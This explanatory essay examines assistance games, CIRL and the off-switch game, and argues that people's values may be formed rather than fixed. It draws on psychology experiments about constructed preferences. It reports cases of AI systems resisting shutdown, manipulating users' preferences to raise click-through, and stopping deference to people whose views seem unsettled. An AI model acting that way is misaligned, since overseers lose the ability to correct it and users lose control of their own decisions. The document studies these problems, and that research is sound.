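# Can a Machine Be Uncertain about Values That Do Not Exist Yet?

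## What it means for a machine to be uncertain about what people want

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that aims to build machines that use evidence to work out what people want, instead of receiving a finished goal from their designers. The fullest proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that machines should serve human preferences while staying uncertain about what those preferences are. He and his colleagues have turned this idea into a family of mathematical models called assistance games. In these models, a machine must serve a person's objective without knowing what it is, and learns about it from the person's behaviour.

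In the models, the person usually already has an objective for the machine to learn. People do not always seem to have one. They often settle what matters to them by choosing, reflecting and arguing, and an AI assistant that talks with them every day will influence that process. In such cases it is unclear what the machine is uncertain about.

### Why a fixed objective is dangerous

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. This works when the objective is right, as in chess, but elsewhere people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned of this in 1960 after seeing a program play checkers far better than its creator. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine, they had better be sure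 that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell gives an extreme case in which a machine with the objective of preventing climate change eliminates humans because they cause it.

A wrong objective is more worrying because the machine may resist people's attempts to correct it. A machine with a fixed objective evaluates every event, including an attempt to switch it off, by its effect on that objective. For almost any goal, a machine achieves less when it is off than when it is on. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, repeats Russell's best-known line on the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a goal and enough competence to see what stands in the way can therefore resist correction without any survival instinct.

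Russell's everyday example is the software that selects content on social media. Its objective is typically to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. The software can raise that probability by learning what the user likes or by changing the user into someone more predictable, and Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. He also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, which is a far larger claim than his argument needs. The argument requires only that people's preferences are part of the world a machine can alter, so altering them may be the easiest way to get a high score.

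### Objectives in people, not in machines

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the problem to how we define intelligence. We call people intelligent when their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and the standard model applies the same definition to machines. The definition suits people because they pursue their own objectives, but machines should pursue ours, which, Russell writes, "are in us, and not in the machines". A machine built to serve our objectives will therefore have to start without knowing what they are.

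*Human Compatible* condenses the proposal into three principles, which Shah reproduces:

1. The machine has one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The safety benefit comes from the machine's uncertainty about what people want. Shah explains this with the off-switch game, a simple model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is *u*, which may be positive or negative. It can act and get *u*, switch itself off and get zero, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows *u* and chooses well will allow the action when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative, so waiting secures the better of *u* and zero. As long as the machine considers both signs possible,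 it does better to wait than to act or shut down, because the person's decision gives it useful information about *u*.

The result has limits. If the person sometimes errs in ways the machine cannot predict, a fairly confident machine may do better to go ahead. Ryan Carey showed that a machine with a wrong belief about the person's objective may ignore the switch, and Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine which has learned all it can will stop deferring and optimise its best estimate. Shah replies that both problems arise mainly when the machine's beliefs are mistaken, since a machine that has learned well will already know that people do not want to die. Both sides are debating how well the machine knows *u*, and both assume that *u* has a value the person can consult.

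### Preferences, values and credences

Ana has been offered a post abroad and asks her AI assistant whether to accept. An objective is whatever a decision-maker's choices aim at, and a preference is a ranking of one thing above another. Russell means a demanding kind, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is an entire course of events, and a lottery is a set of such futures, each with a probability. On this definition, Ana's preference covers much more than "abroad" against "home". For instance, moving might have a two-in-three chance of making her career and a one-in-three chance of leaving her lonely, and her preference ranks that gamble against a safe decade in the town where her parents live.

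The assistant does not know whether home or her career matters more to Ana, so it holds credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Its credences before it hears from her are its prior. Updating means revising them according to how likely her behavior was under each hypothesis. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, and Ana's first question is about flights home. If three in four people who care more about home would open with that question, but only one in four who care more about their careers would, the assistant's credence that home matters more to her rises to 0.75.

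Critics had asked Russell whose values he meant to put into machines. His answer, which Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, an article in the magazine Noema, distinguishes two senses of "value". In everyday speech, values are what people use to help resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell means only the technical sense, so he recommends speaking of preferences instead. On his account, the machine learns to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer, and it treats its predictions as highly uncertain. Nobody installs a moral code.

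This is a good answer to the critics, but it has a cost. A prediction about which life Ana would prefer needs an answer to hit or miss. The technical notion makes it easy to assume one, because it begins from a ranking that already covers every possible future, including futures Ana has never thought about. The everyday notion makes the assumption harder. People use their values while they are making up their minds, and in doing so they sometimes discover, or decide, how much a value weighs with them. Ana's question is of this sort. She may have all the facts about salary and flights and still be asking how much living near her parents should count against work she has wanted for years. Her values, for the purpose of helping her, are whatever gives such considerations their weight in her ranking. Whether they had that weight before she asked is a further matter. (In the 2024 talk Russell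 speaks of human "interests" instead, which shifts the meaning again, since a thing can be in Ana's interest whether or not she prefers it.)

### Hidden, forthcoming and open values

Ana's assistant does not know how much home matters to her. There are three ways for that to be true.

Ana may already care more about home than about the post. Perhaps she has not said so because the offer flatters her, or perhaps she has not noticed. Her value is then hidden, meaning that she has it but the machine does not know it. Russell allows that people may not fully know their own objectives either, writing that "we are uncertain about them ourselves". Formal work often starts from a simpler assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that the human knows the objective and that the robot initially does not.

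Alternatively, suppose Ana has no strong feeling about home today. She will move whatever the assistant says, and after a year away she will miss her family more than she can now imagine. This is a forthcoming value, one she does not have yet but will have whatever the machine does. The assistant can still be right or wrong about it, as a forecaster can be about tomorrow's rain. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies a similar model. A person and an assistant play many rounds, and the person's preference may differ from one round to the next, but the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

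The remaining possibility is that Ana forms her priorities partly by talking to the assistant. It might first ask about her parents' health or about the laboratory she would run. Honest reflection on each question could lead her to a different view of what matters most, and she might afterwards call either view her own. Her value is open, meaning that it does not exist yet and its content depends on what she and the machine go on to do. Even if the assistant could foresee where each conversation would lead, it would have no single answer to what she values most, because that would depend on which question it asked first.

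The model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues excludes open values by assumption, and an appendix shows what can happen without that assumption. In one of their simplest games, a person has three possible preferences but only two signals for conveying them, and the person and the assistant score a point whenever the assistant matches the preference of the round. The best fixed arrangement, picked in hindsight, scores in at least two thirds of the rounds. An adversary who chooses each preference after studying how the pair has played so far can hold them to half the rounds on average. The shortfall remains at least a sixth of all rounds, however long they play. Ana's priorities would respond to the conversation without being chosen to defeat it, and the game involves no persuasion. For her case, the game shows only that a guarantee for preferences that change on their own schedule does not automatically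 extend to preferences that respond to the interaction.

Openness also differs from variability. Ana might lean towards home on Sundays and towards the post on Mondays, with no trend for the assistant to find. *Vision* (2026), a paper on household and workplace assistants that act unprompted, distinguishes between uncertainty caused by too little knowledge and variability inherent in a person's behaviour, and accepts that some preferences will never become predictable. That is sensible advice about Ana's moods, but her values could be open without fluctuating if she had no view until the conversation prompted her to form one.

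Ana could say "I don't know what I want" in any of these situations, but the assistant should respond differently in each. If her value is hidden, good questions can bring it out. If it is forthcoming, the assistant would do better to look at how people like Ana felt a year after they moved. If it is open, the assistant's questions and forecasts help shape it, so telling Ana she will probably come to miss home may help make that true.

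### A gap that Russell acknowledges

In *If We Succeed*, Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences, their tendency to change with experience, among the open problems of the new model and describes it as "of great importance". He finds such change hard to reconcile with rationality. If Ana now wants a life close to her family, becoming someone who does not want it would make her less likely to live that way later, so given her current preferences she should resist the change. But people need plasticity, because newborn infants lack anything like an adult's preferences. Russell suggests that we acquire many of our preferences by adopting those that would explain the behaviour of the people around us.

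The machine then faces two difficulties. Russell, writing H for the human, asks which one it should try to help: "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H?" He also warns that a machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings to make their preferences easier to satisfy, as propaganda does for those in power. The click-through problem thus recurs in the proposal meant to replace the standard model. In 2024 Russell reported some progress, but he still called plasticity "one of the major philosophical problems" and repeated that machines must not satisfy our preferences by manipulating them.

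Russell presents these as separate difficulties, but they look harder together. The question about H2022 and H2035 seems to be a choice between two people with definite preferences, so it fits forthcoming values well. But in warning about moulding, Russell concedes that the machine's behaviour helps determine who H2035 will be. If Ana's assistant can affect which of several later Anas comes about, "help the later Ana" does not yet identify anyone to help. As one possible solution, Shah mentions that the machine could learn Ana's meta-preferences, her preferences about which kinds of change in herself are acceptable. She might welcome a change of heart that came from living abroad and reject one that came from flattery. This would help if she already holds such views, but if she has never considered the matter, her meta-preferences may be as unsettled as the preferences they are meant to govern.

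The objection that people's values may not exist yet is partly an outside criticism and partly an item on the framework's own list of unfinished work. It does not necessarily defeat the proposal, because perhaps only some parts of the proposal need a person's values to be settled before the machine acts. A machine that aims to realise Ana's preferences could perhaps wait for them to form. But a credence of 0.75 that home matters more to her seems to need a fact that makes it accurate or inaccurate, and treating her behaviour as evidence seems to require something behind the behaviour that it is evidence of. It is also unclear whether a machine still gains by letting Ana decide if she makes up her mind only in the act of deciding.

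Russell remarks that if a machine can never get more evidence about the objective, it may as well average over the possibilities and pursue the average, which makes it a standard-model machine with a definite goal again. Uncertainty makes a lasting difference only while the machine can expect to learn more about what he calls the true objectives. But when Ana's priorities are open, what she tells the assistant tomorrow may not be evidence about any objective she has today.

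## Where assistance games fix the objective in advance

Ana's assistant treats what she says as evidence about her objective. In the mathematics of assistance games, that objective exists before anyone says or does anything. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the original model, known as CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. The cooperative version puts the person and the machine in one game and scores both by the person's reward.

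### A draw before the first move

In Definition 1 of the paper, a human H and a robot R play a game with these ingredients:

- a set of world states, *s*;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of "possible static reward parameters, only observed by H";
- a reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, actions and reward parameter θ;
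- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ together;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A random draw from P₀ sets both the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. In each round, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The transition rule then produces the next state.

The parameter θ stands for what the person wants. For Ana, it might be how much she values home relative to career. Unlike the world state, θ has no transition rule, so neither player can change it. The human sees θ at the start, so she never has to work it out.

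In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that how realistic this is depends on what θ stands for. If θ is a welfare function of the kind moral philosophers discuss, describing what we would really want overall, it may well be static, but it is doubtful that people can observe it. If it is closer to how someone feels from day to day, their behaviour tracks it better, but the assumption that it is static is "just wrong". The definition requires θ to be both observable and static, yet the easier it is for Ana to observe θ, the less likely it is to be static. An open value meets neither requirement, since she cannot observe it yet and it will depend on what happens in the game.

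### What the fixed parameter makes possible

Games between players with different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may need to reason about everything the other has seen. In CIRL, the human's only private information is θ, which she sees once at the start. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker, a coordinator that sees only what both players see. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". Because it does not know θ, it faces a decision problem with a hidden state, the pair (*s*, θ). With ten world states and two possible values of θ, there are twenty hidden states, however long the game has lasted.

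The best joint play therefore depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about θ. That belief is a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the decision. Ana's assistant could forget the whole conversation and keep only the credence of 0.75 that home matters more to her. This would be a poor summary if the conversation were forming her priorities. Whether she had already thought about her parents' health would affect how her thinking developed, and a credence about a fixed θ does not record that. The reduction does not strictly require θ to be constant, since the hidden state could also include a θ that changed by a known rule, but it does require a definite θ at every moment.

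Updating has a useful property when θ is fixed. Ana's question about flights home raised the assistant's credence that home matters more to her from 0.5 to 0.75. Any other opening would have lowered it to 0.25. Before she spoke, the two outcomes were equally likely, so the credence the assistant could expect to end up with was 0.5, exactly where it began. For any evidence *x*,

Σₓ P(*x*) P(θ | *x*) = Σₓ P(*x* | θ) P(θ) = P(θ).

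This is conservation of expected belief. A machine that updates this way can expect a good question to move its credence, but not in a chosen direction.

The equation starts from a single P(θ) that is the same whatever the machine does next. CIRL guarantees this by drawing θ before anyone acts. If Ana's priorities are not yet settled, the assistant has no single prior over them. It might have a credence of 0.7 that she will put home first if it asks about her parents, and 0.3 if it asks about the laboratory she would run. Within each conversation, its expected later credence still equals its starting credence, but the assistant selects that starting credence when it chooses which conversation to have.

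### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through a small example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Fifty of each is worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ), which is always 50. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, which exceeds 50 only when θ is above 5/9. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ), which exceeds 50 only when θ is below 4/9. These values are linear in θ, so the robot needs only its mean estimate of θ to choose between them. It makes 90 of one item only if its mean estimate of that item's worth is above 5/9.

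Suppose the robot begins by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average. If she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, also worth 75 on average. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her three choices are equally likely, so the robot's output is worth about 66.7 on average, compared with 50 if it had learned nothing.

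The human can do better still by teaching. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she cared only about her own turn, she would make staples. The robot might then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot produces an output worth 50. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, making one of each brings a total of 1 + 50 = 51, the same as making staples in both turns, which brings 92(1 − θ).

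Only someone who knows that her θ is 0.49 and not 0.40 can teach like this. A person who had never considered what a staple is worth in paperclips would still have to make something, and the robot would still update on it. If she made one of each to keep her options open, the robot would do the same arithmetic and conclude that she valued them about equally, even though she has no θ for it to estimate.

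### Why a machine would wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's decision. Let *U* be the action's value to the person, which the machine is uncertain about, and E[*U*] its expected value. Without waiting, the machine can achieve an expected value of at most max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting for a person who knows *U* and chooses well has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)].

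The proof that waiting is at least as good takes two steps. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is no smaller than *U* and no smaller than 0. Its average is therefore no smaller than E[*U*] and no smaller than 0:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Asking is strictly better than acting alone whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good for the human and some to its being bad. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example of Russell's. Rob, an assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its worth to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking it is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and when she does, the hotel is worth 30 to her on average.

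Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. In the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967, a decision-maker who maximises expected utility, and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, never expects to lose by getting free information before choosing. Neth explains that information is free in this sense only if learning it doesn't change the available options or the utility function. He notes that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, but sets that complication aside. Open values violate the condition, because asking about them helps to determine what the options are worth.

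### Ana's answer in three cases

We can put Ana's decision in the same form with invented numbers. Accepting the post is worth either +10 or −8 to her, with equal probability, and declining is worth 0. If her assistant accepts immediately, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. How much the assistant gains by asking her first depends on where her answer comes from.

| Source of Ana's answer | Accept at once | Ask and do as she says |
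|---|---|---|
| She knows what the move is worth to her | 1 | 5 |
| The worth is fixed, but she has no view and answers at random | 1 | 0.5 |
| Her answer makes the move good or bad for her | 1 | 5 |

In the standard off-switch game, Ana knows whether the move is worth +10 or −8. She says yes if it is worth +10 and no if it is worth −8, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Now suppose the worth of the move is just as fixed, but Ana has no idea what it is. A year abroad will leave her either glad or miserable regardless of what she says today, and her answer is random. The move is worth 1 on average, but she says yes only half the time and gets 0 when she says no. Asking is therefore worth 0.5, so the assistant does better to accept without consulting her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover this case when they replace the human with a chance event unrelated to *U*, such as lightning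 that disables the robot. Waiting for such an event never beats the better of acting and stopping.

Neth distinguishes hearing Ana's answer from obeying it, and only obeying it causes the loss. A machine that heard the answer but could still choose for itself would ignore the coin toss and keep the 1, but a machine that defers has to follow the answer. The advantage of asking can be small even when people usually know what they want. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth anywhere from −10 to 90 to Alice, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40. A chance of about 1.2 per cent that her answer misrepresents her preference is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

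There is more room for error in Ana's case. If her answer matches the true worth of the move with probability *q*, asking is worth 9*q* − 4, so it is better than accepting at once when *q* is above roughly 56 per cent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends this kind of calculation to any belief the robot might hold and any rate of human error. In the paper's game, chance (which game theorists call Nature) first sets the utility of the action, then determines whether the human will act on that utility or, to represent irrationality, on its exact opposite. Every answer is therefore right or wrong about a utility that is already fixed. If Ana had no view, the model would represent her as someone who has one and gets it wrong half the time.

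Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. This seems right, because the child's objective is clear and the child is a poor judge of how to reach it. A machine might treat Ana's hesitation as noise, like a toddler pressing the switch, although nobody knows better than she does what her priorities should be. It would then have a reason to take the decision away from her when it is most hers to make.

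People can also answer badly because they lack facts. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the AI knows things the human does not, and finds that the AI may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. If Ana's assistant knew that the laboratory abroad was about to lose its funding, her yes would be a poor guide to what the move was worth. The assistant could help by telling her, whereas in the coin-toss case it has nothing to tell her.

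In the remaining case, Ana's answer determines what the move is worth. If she says yes, she commits to it, learns the language and works hard, and the move is worth +10. If she says no, she comes to regard the post as exile, and going would be worth −8. She is equally likely to say either. Asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as when she knew her preference, even though she is not reporting anything that was already true. The proof still works because it needs only that she says yes exactly when the move will be good for her, whichever explains the other. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell traced the incentive to a correlation between being switched off and the action being bad, and a correlation can hold with either one explaining the other. Deference can therefore survive without a fixed objective, provided that people's decisions correlate with what turns out to be good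 for them.

The figure of 1 for accepting at once is less secure when Ana's answer creates the worth of the move, because someone then has to specify what happens to her if nobody asks. A fixed worth would be the same either way. The table assumes that she would grow to like or dislike the move with equal chance. If people who are moved without a say always resented it, accepting at once would be worth −8 and asking would look even better. If they always adapted happily, accepting at once would be worth 10 and asking would be the worse choice. The wording of the question may also change the probability that Ana says yes, so that probability is no longer simply something to estimate.

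### When there is nothing to find out

Russell remarks that a machine may as well pursue the average when it can learn nothing more about the objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that such uncertainty can be "integrated out" of the decision. This works because a plan's expected worth is already an average over the possible objectives, so averaging the objectives first doesn't change the ranking of plans. In its final turn, the robot that has seen the human make two staples is still uncertain about θ, but it acts exactly as it would if it had been told that θ is 1/6.

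This changes only if the machine may get more evidence about the true objectives, so Russell says the main difference between his model and the standard one is the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running. Russell's conference slides (2017) give observable human actions and reward signals as examples of such evidence.

Suppose that Ana has no preference about the post and will never form one. Then the assistant has no way to learn whether +10 or −8 is correct. The two values average to +1, so it accepts the post for her. Perversely, it stops consulting Ana because it has correctly recognised that she has no settled view. A designer who tells a machine that human values are indeterminate, hoping to keep it cautious, might therefore make it less cautious.

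The result depends on Ana never forming a preference. If she will form one later, and her choice will fit it, waiting still has value for the same reason as when her answer creates the worth of the move. The assistant is then uncertain about what she will want in the future. Russell's "true objectives" would have to include objectives that do not exist yet, and the original model cannot represent them because it draws θ at the start.

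In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan raised much the same objection as Yudkowsky, that a machine which has learned all it can will stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if preferences drift. He added that if the machine had been set up correctly and had truly resolved its uncertainty, nobody would need the off switch. A static θ rules out preference drift, and so removes one possible reason for a well-informed machine to keep deferring.

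He also suggested that producing information about values unavoidably takes effort, because people have to think hard about what they want and what kind of person they want to be. He concluded that even the best possible interaction would leave part of a person's utility function unidentified. His remark about thinking is compatible with a fixed θ if the thinking brings out an answer that was already implicit, but it would also fairly describe someone forming an open value.

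### People who are still learning what they like

The assumption that people know their own θ has received more attention than the assumption that θ is fixed. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop the first assumption but keep the second. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts, and the player has to find the best one by trying them. In the assistive version, the person names an arm in each round, and the robot can pull that arm or a different one. The person then sees the payout, while the robot sees only which arms she asks for.

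If the person already knows which arm she likes best and only occasionally requests another by mistake, the robot can pull the arm she has requested most often, and the total expected loss stays finite however long they play. The same policy can fail if she is still learning what she likes. An unlucky first try may put her off the best arm, and the robot then keeps pulling the inferior one she asks for. A better robot occasionally pulls a neglected arm so that she can find out what it is like, but rarely enough that the average loss per round approaches zero. This works as long as the arm she requests most often is the one that has given the best results so far.

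Chan and colleagues show that the best person for a robot to assist is sometimes one who chooses poorly but whose choices are informative. A person who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because she never settles on one arm. But the robot can tell from each of her requests whether the last pull won. When every payout is either one or zero, this lets the robot do as well as the best possible player who saw the payouts directly.

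The model still assumes a fixed θ, which is drawn at random at the start, and each arm pays out according to it from then on, no matter how often anyone pulls it. Chan and colleagues begin their paper by observing that preferences change with experience, but in their model only the person's knowledge changes. Hadfield-Menell's example in the interview was someone from a society without tea or coffee, whose first choice between them is little evidence of which they would like. The bandit model fits this person if one of the drinks suits them from the first cup. It does not fit someone who acquires a taste for coffee by drinking it, since the reward from each cup would then depend on the cups before. An acquired taste would also change the effect of the robot's experiments, because trying a neglected option could then shape the person's preference as well as inform them about it.

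*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) takes up the same problem for a machine that only watches. A person acts and receives rewards as she learns, and the machine tries to infer her reward function from her actions. How much it can recover depends on how she learns. If it knows only that her average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero, it can identify the best action but, in general, nothing more. Someone who always picks thrillers might dislike every other kind of film or enjoy them all equally. The machine can learn more if she follows a Boltzmann rule, which means she chooses options more often the better they seem to her, but still sometimes chooses ones that seem worse. The frequency of these lesser choices then shows how much she likes them. If her estimates approach the truth quickly enough, the machine's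 average error can shrink too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film-watcher who explores several genres "before deciding they enjoy thrillers the most". In the mathematics, however, her ground-truth reward function, R*, does not change while she learns, so she is finding out what it already contains rather than deciding anything. Someone whose taste for thrillers grew out of watching them could leave the same record of choices, broad at first and narrow later. Because the predictor has only this record, settled choices do not show that a person discovered a preference she already had. This hardly matters for recommending next week's film, but it matters more for deciding what to show a newcomer, because a different first month might lead to a different taste.

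### Options without an overall ranking

Ana might know exactly what each of her options offers and still be unable to rank them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes this possibility in the off-switch problem. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. Nature draws the human's type, which includes her utility function, and her message is a set of choices, for instance between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility from these choices, then introduces a new recipe, keeps the old one, or lets her decide.

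Two options may be incomparable because the person cannot tell them apart. If their utilities differ by less than some threshold, she selects both. In this version, when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility, much as in the original game. But each option still has a definite utility for her, even when the difference is too small for her to notice, so θ is still fixed, though harder to detect.

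Options can also be incomparable because the person has several utilities. Suppose the post abroad scores 9 for Ana's career and 2 for her life with her family, while staying scores 3 and 8. Benavoli and colleagues consider two criteria for comparing such options. On the stricter one, an option beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Neither of Ana's options beats the other. They prove that when the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, no other choice beats deferring in this sense. They also expect that a robot would defer more often in such cases, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

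This model also fixes something in advance, since Nature draws the whole list of utilities before the human sends her message, but it fixes less than the other models do. There is a fact about how the post scores for career and for family, but no fact about which option is better overall. An assistance game can therefore represent a person whose preferences have gaps, but it gives the machine little guidance at those gaps. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot would be undecided wherever neither act beats the other.

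Ana's question falls in such a gap. If she chooses the post, she may be deciding for the first time how much her career matters compared with her family. Her scores for the two options would not change, and the model would have no record that she had set this weight. The omission matters more if people's choices often create such weights instead of revealing them.

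## Evidence that people form preferences while choosing

If Ana chooses the post abroad, an assistance game treats her choice as evidence of how much her career already mattered to her. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years testing whether choices reveal existing preferences in this way. Many conclude that people often have constructed preferences, which they form while choosing or answering a question rather than recall from memory.

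The experiments are relevant to three different things: Ana's preference between going and staying, the underlying values that determine how much her work and her parents matter to her, and her stated answer, which is what she says or does when asked, such as naming the lowest salary she would accept. She could make up an answer on the spot even if her preference was settled, and she could form a new preference from values she has held for years.

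### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

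Someone with a single ranking should put the higher price on the bet she chose. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the riskier bet whenever they had chosen the safer one. Participants rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not, so they were not indifferent. These bets were imaginary, but 11 of 14 students also made such reversals when they played for real money, after careful instructions and a reminder of their earlier answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

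Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When people compare two bets, they have no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss affected which bet people chose but not what they would pay. The size of the possible win affected what they would pay but not which bet they chose. Similarly, Ana might think mainly about money if her assistant asks what salary would make the move worthwhile, and might think about her parents if it asks whether she wants to go.

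Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether the reversals were just mistakes, which would help defend a fixed objective because assistance games can allow for mistakes. Their model assumed that people truly prefer the safer bet with probability *p*, and make random errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. These three numbers determine how often each combination of choice and price should occur. To match the first experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295, which is impossible because it is never above 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

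The test rules out random error around a single ranking, but not a single ranking with a systematic bias. People's choices may reveal what they really prefer, while a large prize distorts the prices they give. A machine could correct for this if it knew whether the choice or the price was distorted, but it may not be able to tell from behaviour alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a learner that favours simpler explanations cannot tell sensible accounts of a person's goals from absurd ones that fit the same behaviour, such as that she is trying to get as little of what she wants as possible.

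The experimenter also interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three changed their answers only after the experimenter showed how to take their money by selling them the riskier bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet they said they preferred, buying that back at their own lower price, and starting again. The last two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed their answers may have noticed a mistake, or they may have formed a ranking under pressure, and we cannot tell which from the interviews.

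These results give reason to doubt that people had settled preferences, since no single ranking fits both sets of answers unless one set is biased. They give no reason to doubt the underlying values, because everyone apparently wanted to win more and lose less. People varied in how much weight they gave the size of a prize relative to the chance of winning it, and Ana has to set the same kind of weight between her career and her family.

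### Arbitrary prices, applied consistently

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might commit them to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The irrelevant number, known as an anchor, changed their prices but not these rankings.

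People may be unsure how much they will enjoy a bottle of wine, so Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant noise that participants had already heard. They asked some of their 132 participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group then demanded 40 cents on average, and the second 60 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice. In another experiment, 44 students considered three such prices in rising or falling order. Although all of them eventually saw the same three prices, the first one they saw still had the most influence.

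Ariely and colleagues conclude that the first price people give in a new area is partly arbitrary, and that they then keep later prices consistent with it. A machine that learns from behaviour, if it watched only the later rounds, would see people who seemed to know exactly what another thirty seconds of noise was worth to them. It would have no sign that a different first question would have led to different prices.

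The anchor mainly affected people's stated answers, even though real money depended on them. In one version, 90 students also ranked the noise among everyday annoyances such as missing a bus. The anchor changed their prices but not where they ranked the noise. They seem to have had a settled dislike of the noise but no settled price for enduring it. In a further experiment by the same team, anchors also affected how people traded one experience for another, which suggests that the problem is not confined to money.

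### How well the anchoring results have held up

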